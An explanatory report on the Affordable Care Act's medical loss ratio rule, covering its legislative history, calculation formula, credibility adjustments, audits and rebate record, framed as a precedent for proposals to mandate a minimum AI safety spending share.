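# The Affordable Care Act's medical loss ratio as a precedent for a mandated AI safety share

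## What does the medical loss ratio rule require, and why did Congress adopt it?

The medical loss ratio is the share of an insurer's premium income that goes to medical care. The Affordable Care Act (ACA), the health reform law that Congress passed in 2010, set a minimum ratio for American health insurers starting in 2011. The minimum is 80 percent for policies sold to individuals and small employers, and 85 percent for policies sold to large employers. Spending to improve the quality of care counts as medical spending, and an insurer that falls below the minimum must refund the shortfall to its customers.

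Some proposals for regulating artificial intelligence would similarly require developers to spend a fixed minimum share of their research budgets on safety. Insurers have been subject to their minimum for fifteen years, and their record is evidence of how firms respond when a law sets a minimum for one category of their spending.

### What a premium pays for

Most of a health insurance premium goes to claims, the bills that doctors, hospitals and pharmacies send for treating the insurer's members. Part of the rest covers administration, which includes processing those bills, marketing, and commissions to the agents who sell the policies. The remainder is profit. The "loss" in the ratio's name is the insurers' term for a claim they pay.

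*Medical Loss Ratio Requirements Under the Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* (Kirchhoff 2014), a Congressional Research Service report, gives a simple example in which an insurer that collects $100,000 in premiums and spends $85,000 on care has a ratio of 85 percent. The ratio is calculated across a whole block of customers, so someone who paid premiums all year and never saw a doctor gets nothing back if the insurer met the minimum for that block.

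Insurers sell these policies in three markets. In the individual market, people buy coverage for themselves and their families through an agent or one of the ACA's online exchanges. Small employers buy in the small-group market and large ones in the large-group market. The ACA originally drew the line at 100 workers, though regulations let states keep it at 50 until 2016. Large-group insurers face the higher minimum because, as Kirchhoff explains, selling one policy to a big company costs less than signing up the same number of people one at a time, so Congress expected overhead to take a smaller part of the premium.

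The minimum ratio applies only to fully insured plans, in which the insurer collects the premium and bears the cost of claims. Many employers, especially large ones, use self-funded plans, which are exempt. In these plans, the employer pays its workers' medical bills out of its own money and often hires an insurance company only to handle the paperwork, for a fee, without taking on the main risk.

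The rule exempts self-funded plans, which account for most employer coverage. *2026 Medical Loss Ratio Rebates* (McGough, Ortaliza and Cox, 2026), an analysis for the health policy research group KFF, puts about two-thirds of people with insurance through work in such plans. KFF's *Health Insurer Financial Performance in 2024* (2026) gives 63 percent of covered workers for 2024, and Kirchhoff cites 58.6 percent of private-sector enrollees for 2012. These figures count slightly different groups, so they don't show a reliable trend. The rule also exempts dental, vision and long-term care insurance. Medigap policies, which fill gaps in Medicare, the federal program for older and disabled people, have their own lower minimums of 65 percent for individual policies and 75 percent for group policies.

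### From accounting measure to legal minimum

The insurance industry used the loss ratio long before Congress took an interest in it. *Loss Ratios and Health Coverages* (American Academy of Actuaries, 1998) describes its uses. Insurers priced policies to meet a target ratio and sought premium increases when claims pushed the ratio above the target, and some tied pay to it. Stock analysts preferred a low ratio because it left more room for profit and to absorb losses in a bad year, while consumer raters preferred a high one because it meant more of the premium went to benefits.

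State regulators used the medical loss ratio to review premiums. An insurer filing new rates would show the ratio it expected, and if that ratio met the state's minimum, the regulator could treat the premium as reasonable for the benefits offered. *Medical Loss Ratio Regulation under the Affordable Care Act* (Harrington, 2013), a critical study funded by the insurance industry's AHIP Foundation, reports that before 2010 about half the states had such a requirement for individual policies and roughly 20 had one for group policies. The minimums typically ran from 60 to 75 percent. The Center for American Progress, in *Medical Loss Ratio Reform Can Help Curb Corporate Power*, counts 34 states, but it includes states that used the ratio as a benchmark without setting a minimum.

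In most of these states, the regulator checked a forecast before the insurer sold the policy, and if claims were then lower than forecast, the insurer kept the difference. The American Academy of Actuaries, however, describes rules for certain Medigap policies, and in some states for individual or small-group policies, that required insurers to guarantee their actual loss ratios. The idea of refunding a shortfall therefore predated 2010, but applying it nationally to mainstream health insurance was new.

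The ratio also had a well-known critic by then. In "Use and Abuse of the Medical Loss Ratio to Measure Health Plan Performance", published in *Health Affairs* in 1997, James Robinson, a health economist at the University of California, Berkeley, warned that the ratio is a product of accounting and does not measure the quality of care. The Pacific Research Institute, a free-market think tank that opposes such minimums, later quoted him calling it "an accounting monstrosity that enthralls the unsophisticated observer".

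The actuaries' 1998 paper uses an example to show how a minimum loss ratio can penalize a plan that charges less for the same coverage. Plan A charges $100, pays $80 in benefits and spends $20 on expenses, for a ratio of 80 percent. Plan B offers identical coverage but manages its patients' care more closely, which raises its expenses to $25 and cuts its claims to $70. It can therefore charge $95, and its ratio is 74 percent. Under a bare 80 percent minimum, Plan A would pass, but Plan B would owe a $6 refund.

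An insurer's medical loss ratio also depends on how it classifies its expenses. In another of the American Academy of Actuaries' examples, two companies each collect $100, pay $80 in claims and spend $5 reviewing whether treatments are necessary. One is a health maintenance organization, a plan that runs or closely controls its own network of doctors, and it counts the $5 as a medical cost. The other is a conventional insurer and counts the $5 as overhead. The first company reports a ratio of 85 percent, and the second reports 80 percent.

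*Provider-sponsored insurers, medical loss ratios, and quality ratings in ACA marketplaces* (Hua and Cho, 2026) provides some direct evidence on Robinson's point. It compares exchange insurers' medical loss ratios with their federal five-star quality ratings for 2020 to 2023. A ratio ten percentage points higher was associated with a rating 0.15 stars higher (95 percent confidence interval, 0.09 to 0.21). The association is statistically significant but small, and the data cannot show that higher medical spending produced the better ratings. Robinson's warning mostly holds, because a person choosing between an insurer at 80 percent and one at 90 would learn little from the ratio about which gives better care.

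### Section 2718

Congress put the ratio into federal law through the ACA, which added section 2718 to the Public Health Service Act. Bell (2015) notes in *The ACA's Medical Loss Ratio Provisions* that the section never uses the term "medical loss ratio". According to Bell, who chaired the actuaries' working group on the regulation, a November 2009 draft set the minimums at 75 and 80 percent. In December the drafters raised them to 80 and 85 percent and, in the same revision, added a reference to "loss adjustment expense", which is roughly the cost of processing claims. Counting that cost as medical spending would have made insurers' reported ratios much higher and the new minimums easier to meet.

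The regulators decided against it, so insurers got the higher minimums without the looser definition that seems to have accompanied them. Bell calls the evidence anecdotal, and the section is worded too unclearly for anyone to be sure what its drafters meant. Still, the episode shows that the strictness of a percentage in a statute depends on how someone defines what counts toward it.

Much of the rule came from that later stage. Congress asked the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the body through which state insurance regulators coordinate, to write the definitions. It delivered them in October 2010, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) adopted them that December with some relief for unusual policies, a month before the rule took effect. HHS also chose how to apply the 80 and 85 percent minimums, assuming from the start that the minimum depended on the market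 and not on the company. The statute attaches the 80 percent figure to an insurer "offering coverage in the small group market or the individual market". Bell argues that a literal reading could have let any insurer with some individual customers in a state apply 80 percent to its large-group business there as well, which would have rewarded insurers for entering the more heavily regulated markets.

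Compared with the older state rules, the federal minimum was higher and applied to actual results instead of forecasts. Its formula was also more generous to insurers because it counted quality improvement spending alongside medical claims and subtracted certain taxes and fees from premiums.

### What the rule was for

In the U.S. Code, the headings of section 2718 and its first subsection give two aims: *Bringing down the cost of health care coverage* and "Clear accounting for costs". When HHS issued its regulation in 2010, it said the purposes were to make insurers more transparent and accountable about how they spend money, and to set minimum standards to help ensure that policyholders get value for their premiums (quoted in Kirchhoff).

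Supporters believed that weak competition and opaque pricing had let insurers run up overhead and profit, especially in the individual and small-group markets. They expected public reporting to expose this spending and a minimum ratio to limit it. Congress paired the ratio with a provision on premiums. From September 2011, insurers that proposed increases above 10 percent had to justify them publicly, although HHS had no power to block an increase. As Harrington points out, the two tests apply at different times. Regulators compare the premium with forecast costs before the year begins, and the ratio is calculated from actual costs afterwards, so a premium that regulators accept as reasonable can still trigger a refund.

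Harrington also doubted that there was much money to recover. By his calculation, claims had averaged 87.7 percent of premiums across all private health coverage since 1965, with little or no trend, and the profits of publicly traded health insurers averaged 3.5 percent of revenue from 1991 to 2011. Given those numbers, it seems right that no limit on margins could make insurance dramatically cheaper for the country as a whole. But his average includes the self-funded plans that the rule exempts, and it combines the markets that worried Congress with large-employer coverage, where overhead is lower. It is therefore a poor measure of how much an individual buyer in 2010 stood to gain.

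### Dates, exceptions and sanctions

The minimum applied from the start of 2011. HHS measured it by calendar year, so it covered some premiums that insurers had set before the ACA passed. Insurers filed their first reports by June 1, 2012, and owed their first rebates by August 1. According to McGough and colleagues, rebates totaled $14.4 billion before the 2026 round.

HHS could lower the 80 percent minimum in a state where that minimum might destabilize the individual market, for instance by driving insurers out. Seventeen states and Guam requested a reduction, and seven states received one. Maine kept a minimum of 65 percent through 2013. Georgia started at 70 percent and Iowa at 67, and both were at 80 by the third year. States may also set higher minimums. Healthinsurance.org's guide *Medical loss ratio* lists 88 percent in Massachusetts and 82 percent in New York for individual and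 small-group policies.

Minimums also apply to public programs. Since 2014, an 85 percent minimum has covered Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers deliver Medicare benefits, and the private drug plans of Medicare's Part D. In 2016, HHS extended an 85 percent standard to managed care in Medicaid, the joint federal and state program for people on low incomes. States typically pay a Medicaid plan a fixed sum per member in advance, so the plan keeps more if it spends less on care. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget explains in *Improving Accountability in Medicaid Medical Loss Ratios* that this incentive is the worry behind a minimum.

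The penalty for missing the minimum depends heavily on the program. In the commercial markets, the rebate is nearly the only penalty. An insurer with a large-group ratio of 82 percent gives back 3 percent of premiums, which leaves it no worse or better off than if it had spent that money on claims. Insurers that fail to report or to pay what they owe face fines of $100 a day for each person affected. An insurer that misses the minimum every year but pays its rebates on time breaks no rule, although a small insurer that misses it three years in a row loses a statistical allowance for its size. Some insurers, mainly Blue Cross Blue Shield plans, also risk losing a tax benefit under a separate section of the ACA.

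The federal rule for Medicaid is looser still. States must set their payments so that plans can be expected to reach 85 percent, but KFF notes that no federal rule requires a plan to repay money when it falls short. Most states that use such plans require repayment in at least some cases.

Medicare's version of the rule is the strictest. A plan with $1,000 of revenue and a ratio of 82 percent, three points below the 85 percent minimum, pays the government $30, much as a commercial insurer would pay its customers. After three consecutive years below the minimum, the government closes the contract to new members, and after five it terminates the contract. Both penalties are delayed because each year's figures come in the following year. On the schedule Kirchhoff describes, a contract that failed from 2014 through 2016 would close to new members in 2018, and one that kept failing through 2018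 would end in 2020.

The government has rarely used the enrollment ban. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that wants the rule tightened, counts eight plans barred since 2020, in a program that covered about 33 million people in 2024. The suspension letters it cites run from September 2021 to September 2024, and five of the eight are dated September 2, 2021. Four of the plans have UnitedHealthcare in their names. A fifth, Care Improvement Plus South Central, appears to belong to the same group, because its letter was addressed to an executive who had also received two of the UnitedHealthcare letters. The Center lists no contract that the government terminated for falling below the minimum ratio for five years in a row.

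## How is the ratio calculated?

An insurer calculates a separate ratio for each market in each state where it sells policies. A company that sells to individuals, small employers and large employers in two states therefore has six ratios, and a high ratio in one market cannot offset a low one in another. For student health plans, however, insurers combine their results nationally.

The rules are in Part 158 of Title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the HHS regulation that carries out section 2718. eCFR's *Formula for calculating an issuer's medical loss ratio*, a page of the government's online edition of the code, sets out the basic calculation:

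> Ratio = (claims + quality improvement expenses) ÷ (premiums − taxes and regulatory fees)

A small insurer then adds a credibility adjustment, an allowance for the effect of chance on its results. Premiums minus taxes and fees are the insurer's adjusted premiums. If the ratio is below the minimum, the insurer multiplies the shortfall by its adjusted premiums to find what it owes:

> Rebate = (minimum ratio − insurer's ratio) × adjusted premiums

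### A worked example

Suppose an insurer sells individual policies in one state, where the minimum ratio is 80 percent. The insurer is large enough that no credibility adjustment applies, and the example uses a single year of results.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Premiums | $500 million |
| Taxes and regulatory fees | $20 million |
| Adjusted premiums | $480 million |
| Claims | $365 million |
| Quality improvement expenses | $5 million |
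| Counted spending (claims plus quality improvement) | $370 million |
| Ratio (370 ÷ 480) | 77.1 percent |
| Counted spending needed to reach 80 percent | $384 million |
| Rebate | $14 million |

The regulation rounds the ratio to a tenth of a percentage point, which would make the rebate $13.92 million. The unrounded $14 million is easier to work with.

Before the rebate, this insurer has $110 million left for administration and profit. Afterwards it has $96 million, which is 20 percent of its adjusted premiums. The minimum ratio therefore also limits administration and profit combined, but the insurer can choose how to divide the $96 million between them.

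The legal formula is also more favorable to the insurer than the simple loss ratio, which is claims divided by premiums. The simple ratio would be 73 percent here. Adding quality improvement expenses to claims raises it to 74 percent, and subtracting taxes and fees from premiums raises it to 77.1 percent.

### What counts as a claim

In the regulation, "incurred claims" are the cost of care that members received during the year, whether or not the insurer has paid for it yet. According to the copy of the regulation on CustomsMobile, a website that reprints federal rules, insurers count what they paid for that care up to March 31 of the following year. They then add a claims reserve, which is their own estimate of what they still owe for bills they have received but not settled and for care that has not yet been billed. They base this estimate on past experience, adjusted for changes such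 as more frequent or more expensive claims.

Claims include fixed payments to doctors for looking after a group of patients. They also include bonuses to doctors and hospitals if the bonuses depend on clear, measurable standards of clinical care or quality.

Insurers must subtract some of the money that comes back to them, including overpayments they recover from doctors and hospitals and rebates from drug manufacturers. Many insurers hire a pharmacy benefit manager, a company that runs the drug benefit and pays pharmacies, and sometimes keeps part of the rebates. Since 2022, insurers have also had to subtract the part that the pharmacy benefit manager keeps.

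Another provision requires insurers to report the margins of outside vendors as overhead. If a vendor pays a clinic $80 for a scan and charges the insurer $100, only the $80 counts as a claim. The other $20 covers the vendor's administration and profit. The insurer often needs the vendor's records to separate the two amounts.

An insurer cannot count the cost of preventing fraud as quality improvement, but it can add the money it recovers from fraudulent claims to its claims total, up to the amount it spent on reducing fraud. For example, an insurer that spends $2 million and recovers $3 million can add $2 million. It cannot add anything for fraudulent claims it stops before paying them.

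The ACA's risk adjustment program transfers money from some individual and small-group insurers with healthier members to others with sicker ones. Most insurers add what they pay to their claims and subtract what they receive. This can make an insurer with very sick members appear to spend little on care, because the receipts cancel out much of its claims. Starting with 2026, certain insurers may add the receipts to their premiums instead.

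In the regulation's example of the new option, an insurer collects $90,000 in premiums, receives $110,000 in risk adjustment and has $151,250 in claims. After taxes and a separate subsidy, its ratio is 75 percent and it owes $9,250. Under the ordinary method, the same insurer would have a ratio of about 38 percent and owe about $31,000. The whole difference comes from where the formula puts the risk adjustment payment.

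### What counts as quality improvement

Some of an insurer's own activities can improve its members' health, such as employing nurses to check on people with diabetes. eCFR's *Activities that improve health care quality* sets four conditions for counting such spending:

- The insurer must design the activity to improve the quality of health care.
- The activity must make good outcomes more likely, in ways that someone can measure objectively and verify.
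- It must be for the insurer's members. It can benefit other people too, but only if that adds no cost.
- It must rest on medical evidence, accepted best practice or the criteria of a recognized professional or government body.

The activity's primary purpose must also fall into one of five categories: improving health outcomes, preventing hospital readmissions, improving patient safety, promoting wellness, or making better use of health data. The categories cover work such as coordinating care for chronic illness, planning hospital discharges, checking for dangerous drug interactions, and coaching people who want to quit smoking. Information technology that supports the work also counts. Since 2021, insurers in all three markets have been able to count rewards they pay to members in wellness programs, which only group insurers could do before.

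The regulation also lists what insurers cannot count as quality improvement: marketing, fraud prevention, claims-processing systems, the cost of building a network of doctors, and checks on doctors' credentials. They also cannot count reviews of whether treatment is necessary if the reviews take place during or after the treatment. They can count reviews done beforehand, but only the portion that meets the definition of quality improvement. The two companies in the American Academy of Actuaries' example, which classified the same $5 of treatment reviews differently, would now have to classify it the same way.

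An insurer must also leave out any activity designed primarily to control costs, and this exclusion is harder to apply. A nurse who calls patients after they leave the hospital may keep them healthier and also save the insurer the cost of a second stay. Whether the insurer can count her salary depends on the program's primary purpose, which the insurer is the first to judge. It must explain in its annual filing how each expense meets the definition. It can't count an activity that the regulation doesn't list unless HHS approves it.

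### Overhead, premiums and taxes

Everything else the insurer spends is overhead. Each expense can go under only one heading, unless it partly meets one definition and partly another, in which case the insurer must split it.

The insurer starts with premiums, the amount customers paid for coverage, and subtracts state taxes on premiums, most state and federal taxes on its business, and fees that pay for government regulators. It cannot subtract fines, payroll taxes or federal tax on its investment income. An insurer exempt from federal income tax can subtract spending on community programs, such as childhood immunization, up to 3 percent of premiums or the state's highest premium tax rate, whichever is greater.

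In the worked example, an extra $1 million of claims or quality improvement expenses cuts the rebate by $1 million. An extra $1 million of taxes cuts it by $800,000, because taxes lower the amount to which the 80 percent applies.

Governments set the taxes, but the insurer decides how to divide shared costs. A large insurance group may use the same offices, staff and computer systems for several companies. Each company may sell policies in several states and markets, and may also handle self-funded business that the rule exempts. The insurer must use the method it expects to be most accurate, describe it in its filing and keep the supporting data.

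### The three-year average

In actual filings, the ratio covers the reporting year and the two years before it. The insurer divides its total counted spending for all three years by its total adjusted premiums for the same period, so a year with more business carries more weight.

Using a three-year ratio can cancel or spread out a rebate. Suppose the insurer in the example also had adjusted premiums of $480 million in each of the two previous years. If it spent $395 million on claims and quality improvement in each of those years, its three-year ratio would be 80.6 percent, and it would owe nothing despite the latest year's 77.1 percent. If it spent exactly 80 percent in both earlier years, its three-year ratio would be 79.0 percent, and it would owe about $4.7 million, one-third of the $14 million.

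The weak year stays in the calculation for two more filings. If the insurer's business stayed the same size and it spent exactly 80 percent in both following years, it would pay another $4.7 million each time, and the three payments would total $14 million. But an insurer multiplies the three-year shortfall by its latest year's premiums, so growth could push the total above what it owed for the weak year. The regulation lets insurers cap their payments to prevent this.

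The three-year average began with the 2013 reporting year. In 2011, every insurer used a single year of data. In 2012, large insurers again used one year, while smaller ones combined two. Rebates from the first two rounds therefore followed annual results much more closely than later rebates did.

### The credibility adjustment

An insurer with few members can miss the minimum by chance. Suppose it collects $6,000 a year in adjusted premiums per member. With 1,000 members, it collects $6 million, and one member with $300,000 in medical bills raises its ratio by five percentage points. With 75,000 members, the same bills raise the ratio by less than a tenth of a point.

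Random variation in claims also hurts insurers, because they owe a rebate after a period of unusually low claims but get nothing back after a period of unusually high ones. A small insurer that priced its policies to land exactly on the minimum ratio would sometimes owe rebates because its members happened to stay healthy.

The size of the credibility adjustment depends on the insurer's life-years, its total months of coverage divided by 12. One person with coverage for a full year is one life-year. The insurer adds up three years of them, so a company with a steady 25,000 members reaches 75,000 life-years and gets no adjustment. CustomsMobile's copy of the regulation includes the official values:

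| Life-years over three years | Percentage points added to the ratio |
|---|---|
| 75,000 or more | 0 |
| 50,000 | 1.2 |
| 25,000 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 2.6 |
| 5,000 | 3.7 |
| 2,500 | 5.2 |
| 1,000 | 8.3 |
| Fewer than 1,000 | HHS presumes that the insurer meets the minimum |

An insurer between two sizes gets an adjustment between their two values. The adjustment is larger for policies with high deductibles (the amounts patients pay before their coverage begins), because insurers then pay only the larger bills, which are harder to predict. An average deductible of $5,000 multiplies the adjustment by about 1.4, and one of $10,000 or more multiplies it by about 1.7.

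These additions can decide whether an insurer owes a rebate. The company in the worked example has a ratio of 77.1 percent before any adjustment. If it had only 10,000 life-years and low deductibles, its adjusted ratio would be 79.7 percent, and it would refund 0.3 percent of its adjusted premiums instead of 2.9 percent. With 5,000 life-years, its ratio would be 80.8 percent and it would owe nothing.

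A small insurer could also aim below the minimum every year and rely on the adjustment to make up the difference. The regulation therefore withdraws the adjustment from an insurer whose ratio, calculated separately for each of the three years, is below the minimum in all three. An insurer with fewer than 1,000 life-years in any of those years still keeps the adjustment.

### Filing and payment

Insurers calculate their own ratios. They file a report by July 31 with the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the HHS agency that runs the rule. According to CMS's *Instructions for the 2022 MLR Reporting Year*, the figures on an insurer's form determine its ratio. Insurers must pay any rebates by September 30, and an insurer that pays late owes its customers interest of at least 10 percent a year. If a rebate would weaken an insurer's finances too much, HHS can let it pay later, with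 interest.

Individual customers get their rebates as a check, a credit toward future premiums or a refund to the card or account they paid from. In group plans, the insurer normally sends the money to the employer, which may have to share it with its workers.

CMS checks the filings in two ways, according to its *CCIIO Examinations, Audits and Reviews of Issuers*. (CCIIO is CMS's office for private insurance.) In an internal review, staff look for omissions, errors and questionable figures, and compare the filing with a similar report that the insurer gives state regulators. In an external examination, auditors test every part of the filing against the insurer's records for the reporting year and the two years before it. They ask for data on individual claims and quality improvement transactions, contracts with vendors and related companies, and an explanation of how the insurer divided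 its shared costs.

The examinations began in 2015 with filings for 2013, according to CMS's *MLR Examinations*. States can conduct their own, such as the California Department of Insurance's *Anthem Blue Cross Life and Health Insurance Company MLR Examination* (2025). HHS can accept a state's findings if the state meets certain conditions, which the compliance publisher J. J. Keller reproduces. For example, the state must report whether the insurer's quality improvement spending fits the definition.

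### How long a correction takes

In March 2026, Anthem, one of the country's largest health insurers, announced additional rebates for policies from 2021. Anthem's *2021 Incremental MLR Premium Rebates to Mail in March 2026* attributes them to "minor discrepancies" that regulators found in examinations of its business in New Hampshire, Colorado and California. The same notice covers extra rebates for 2018 and 2019 in three states. Those arose because Anthem received federal subsidies for claims after it had paid the original rebates.

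CMS's *Report on the Medical Loss Ratio Examination* (2026) covers Rocky Mountain Hospital and Medical Service, the Anthem company that sells policies in Colorado and Nevada. CMS had not previously examined the company's filings. The company reported a ratio of 77.3 percent in Colorado's small-group market for 2021 and paid rebates of $8,546,469. CMS recalculated the ratio as 77.1 percent, which added $629,996 to the rebates.

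Most of that correction came from prescription drugs. The company had miscalculated the gap between what it paid its pharmacy benefit manager and what the manager paid pharmacies, so it counted part of the manager's margin as claims. It had also reported the estimated cost of the manager's clinical services, such as safety monitoring, as claims. CMS moved about half of this cost to quality improvement. The company had already reported the other half as quality improvement, so it had counted that half twice. In the small-group market, these errors inflated claims by about $2.5 million over three years.

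Even a full examination left some of the company's figures unverified. The company lacked adequate records for $265 million in drug costs for federal employees, which it had reported in the large-group market. It also said it could not obtain the pharmacy benefit manager's margin for its own members alone, so it had estimated the margin using members of related companies. CMS could not determine how much this affected the ratio, so it made no adjustment. CMS accepted the company's plans to fix its procedures after reading its written response, without testing whether the fixes worked.

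The same report contains an example of the credibility adjustment. In Nevada's small-group market, the company's counted spending was 78.4 percent of adjusted premiums after CMS's corrections. The adjustment raised its ratio to 80.0 percent, so the company owed no rebate.

The original Colorado rebates for 2021 were due by September 30, 2022. The company filed its corrected report on January 27, 2026, and mailed the additional rebates on April 8, about three and a half years after the deadline. CMS published its final report in June.

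The delay varies by examination. CMS's *Report on the Medical Loss Ratio Examination* for Tufts Associated Health Maintenance Organization, in Massachusetts, covers the company's 2019 filing and is dated July 2025, nearly five years after the deadline for that year's rebates. CMS's 2026 reports on Hometown Health Providers, in Nevada, and Alliance Health and Life, in Michigan, cover 2022 filings and came two and a half to three years after the deadline. HHS can order an insurer to pay missing rebates with interest, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the audit rules, but an insurer that misreports its ratio can keep that money for years first.

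### The figures that depend most on the insurer

Many of the figures in the formula can be checked against outside records. Customers know what they paid in premiums, governments know what they collected in taxes, and hospitals unaffiliated with the insurer have their own records of the bills it paid. Three entries depend much more on the insurer's own judgment or dealings.

Quality improvement expenses count toward the ratio. The insurer in the worked example has $110 million in overhead and profit. If it could classify $14 million of its existing overhead as quality improvement, it would owe no rebate, even though its customers would get no additional care.

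The insurer could also eliminate the rebate by raising its claims reserve, the estimate of unpaid bills, by $14 million, which is less than 4 percent of its total claims. Some error is unavoidable in any such estimate, so an auditor may struggle to tell an honest mistake from a deliberate overestimate.

The third is what the insurer pays to companies under the same ownership. If the insurer's parent company also owns clinics, the clinics' charges for treating members count as claims, including any profit in the price. If the clinics charged $14 million more for the same care, the insurer would meet the minimum and the parent would keep the money.

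## How much have insurers paid back, and what does that show?

Insurers paid $1.1 billion in rebates in 2012, the first year, and far less in each of the next five. Payments then climbed to a record $2.46 billion in 2020. McGough and colleagues report that insurers expect to pay $759 million in 2026, which would bring the total since 2012 to about $15.1 billion.

The table shows the rebates insurers paid each year and the years of results that determined the amounts. The totals through 2025 are CMS figures, which healthinsurance.org collects in *Billions in ACA rebates show 80/20 Rule’s impact*.

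| Year paid | Total rebates | Results that determined them |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | $1.1 billion | 2011 |
| 2013 | $504 million | 2012 (2011–2012 for smaller insurers) |
| 2014 | $332 million | 2011–2013 |
| 2015 | $469 million | 2012–2014 |
| 2016 | $397 million | 2013–2015 |
| 2017 | $447 million | 2014–2016 |
| 2018 | $707 million | 2015–2017 |
| 2019 | $1.37 billion | 2016–2018 |
| 2020 | $2.46 billion | 2017–2019 |
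| 2021 | $2.01 billion | 2018–2020 |
| 2022 | $1.03 billion | 2019–2021 |
| 2023 | $947 million | 2020–2022 |
| 2024 | $958 million | 2021–2023 |
| 2025 | $1.64 billion | 2022–2024 |
| 2026 (estimate) | $759 million | 2023–2025 |

The 2026 figure comes from preliminary estimates that insurers gave state regulators. It can't yet be checked against a final federal total, because the newest results on CMS's *Medical Loss Ratio Data and System Resources* are for the 2024 reporting year. Such estimates can be inaccurate. KFF (2020) predicted rebates of about $2.7 billion for 2020, roughly 10 percent more than insurers ended up paying.

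### Rebates compared with premiums

Rebates are a very small part of what customers pay. The next table covers the 2024 reporting year, for which insurers paid rebates in 2025. It combines CMS counts of the people covered with premiums from *A Brief Summary of the 2024 Health Insurance Medical Loss Ratio* (2026), an analysis of the federal filings by the data firm Mark Farrah Associates.

| Market | Premiums | Rebates | Share of premiums | People | Average per person |
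|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | $159 billion | $1.18 billion | 0.74 percent | 5.1 million | $233 |
| Small group | $74 billion | $274 million | 0.37 percent | 1.4 million | $190 |
| Large group | $276 billion | $186 million | 0.07 percent | 2.1 million | $91 |

Across the three markets, insurers returned about 32 cents of every $100 in premiums. Even when rebate payments reached a record in 2020, rebates in the individual market were 2 percent of that market's premiums, according to Mark Farrah Associates.

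A few companies pay much of the money. Centene, the largest insurer in the individual market, owed $834 million for 2024, which was about half of all rebates in the country and 2.83 percent of its premiums in that market. One company's pricing can therefore change the national total substantially, even if most insurers change nothing. Rebates also varied by state. No insurer owed anything in nine states, while the average rebate in Alabama was $610 per person.

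### Who receives the money

In the individual market, insurers base the rebate on the full premium, including any part that a federal subsidy covered. Someone whose subsidy covered the whole premium can therefore still receive a full rebate.

Workers usually receive less than the averages suggest, because the insurer pays the rebate to their employer. According to the Government Accountability Office's *Private Health Insurance* (2014), employers must divide the rebate in proportion to who paid the premium. If a company pays 80 percent of the premium, it can keep $152 of a $190 rebate and owes its workers the other $38. It can pay them directly or, as CMS (2016) notes, benefit them in another way, such as by lowering their future premiums. Insurers don't have to send rebates below $5 for individual customers or $20 for groups.

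### Why rebates peaked in 2020

The record began with a bad period for insurers. In 2016, the average medical loss ratio in the individual market was 92.9 percent, according to BenefitsPRO (2018), up from 91.8 percent in 2015. That left insurers about 7 percent of adjusted premiums for overhead and profit.

Insurers raised individual premiums steeply for 2018 to make up for the loss of federal cost-sharing reduction payments, which had reimbursed them for charging low-income customers smaller deductibles and copayments. Premiums ended up well above what claims required. McGough and colleagues attribute the record rebates largely to the high margins of that one year.

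Because rebates are based on a three-year average, results from 2018 counted toward the rebates of 2019, 2020 and 2021. In the 2019 round, the average still included 2016, and that year's high claims offset some of the profit from 2018. In the 2020 round, the average no longer included 2016. Rebates in the individual market rose from $133 million in 2018 (CMS, *2017 MLR Rebates by State*) to $1.72 billion in 2020 (CMS, *2019 MLR Rebates by State*). That increase accounts for about 90 percent of the rise in the national total over those two years.

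McGough and colleagues also point to the pandemic, because patients used less care in 2020 than insurers had expected. This can help explain the $2 billion that insurers paid in 2021, but not the record payments in 2020, which depended on results from 2017 to 2019.

After 2018, insurers mostly held premiums flat or cut them while claims rose. By 2022, when the 2018 results were no longer part of the average used to calculate rebates, rebates had fallen by more than half from their peak. They jumped again in 2025, mainly because of Centene, which had made more profit on individual policies than any other insurer for two years in a row.

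### How an insurer can lose money and still owe a rebate

McGough and colleagues calculate that the simple loss ratio in the individual market averaged 93 percent in 2025, well above the year before. It averaged 87 percent in the small-group market and 91 percent in the large-group market. In the NAIC's annual commentary on the industry, state regulators attribute the higher claims to high health care costs and heavier use of care. Ratios rose at all five leading insurers in the individual market, according to Mark Farrah Associates' *Profitability of the Individual and Small Group Health Insurance Markets in 2025*, and Centene's rose the most, by 12.9 percent.

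Some of these insurers will still owe rebates for 2025, because the three-year average includes the two better years before it. Suppose an insurer has adjusted premiums of $480 million every year and ratios of 71 percent in 2023, 73 percent in 2024 and 93 percent in 2025. Its three-year ratio is 79 percent, one point below the minimum for individual policies, so it owes $4.8 million in 2026. Yet in 2025 it had only $33.6 million left after claims and quality improvement, which may not have covered its overhead.

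The $4.8 million would go to the people who had coverage in 2025, although the insurer made its excess profit in 2023 and 2024. A customer who paid too much in 2023 and then switched to another company would get nothing.

The cycle may soon repeat. Premiums on the ACA's exchanges rose by more than 20 percent for 2026, the steepest increase since 2018. If claims turn out lower than insurers expected, the 2026 results will raise rebates from 2027 through 2029.

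### What happened to overhead and profit

The rule could force a change only at insurers below the minimum, and many insurers already met it when the rule began. GAO's *Private Health Insurance* (October 2011), published before any company had filed its first report, concluded from early data that most insurers would have met or exceeded the new standards.

GAO's 2014 report followed what happened next, using the filings that insurers made to CMS for 2011 and 2012. The share of insurers meeting the minimum rose from 76 to 79 percent, counting each company's business in each state and market separately. The median ratio rose from 87.5 to 88 percent. GAO also broke down where the premiums went, as percentages of adjusted premiums:

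| | Individual, 2011 | Individual, 2012 | All markets, 2011 | All markets, 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 82.5 | 84.7 | 86.7 | 87.3 |
| Quality improvement | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Overhead | 16.1 | 15.5 | 9.6 | 9.3 |
| Surplus before rebates | 0.7 | −1.1 | 3.0 | 2.6 |

Insurers in the individual market, taken together, were already spending 83.3 percent of premiums on claims and quality improvement in 2011, more than the rule required. Some still owed rebates, totaling $401 million, because the rule applies to each insurer separately.

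The next year, rebates in the individual market halved to $201 million. Insurers' overhead fell by 0.6 percentage points, but their surplus fell by three times as much and became a loss. Most of the improvement in the individual market's ratio therefore came from lower profits, and only a small part from lower overhead.

Michael McCue of Virginia Commonwealth University and Mark Hall of Wake Forest University gave a more favorable account in a study for the Commonwealth Fund, a health policy foundation. The study followed the rule through 2013 and estimated that consumers gained more than $5 billion in three years, the trade journal AJMC reported. Rebates made up less than $2 billion of that, and the rest was lower overhead spending. The study also found no change in spending on quality improvement, which agrees with the figure of about 1 percent of premiums in GAO's data.

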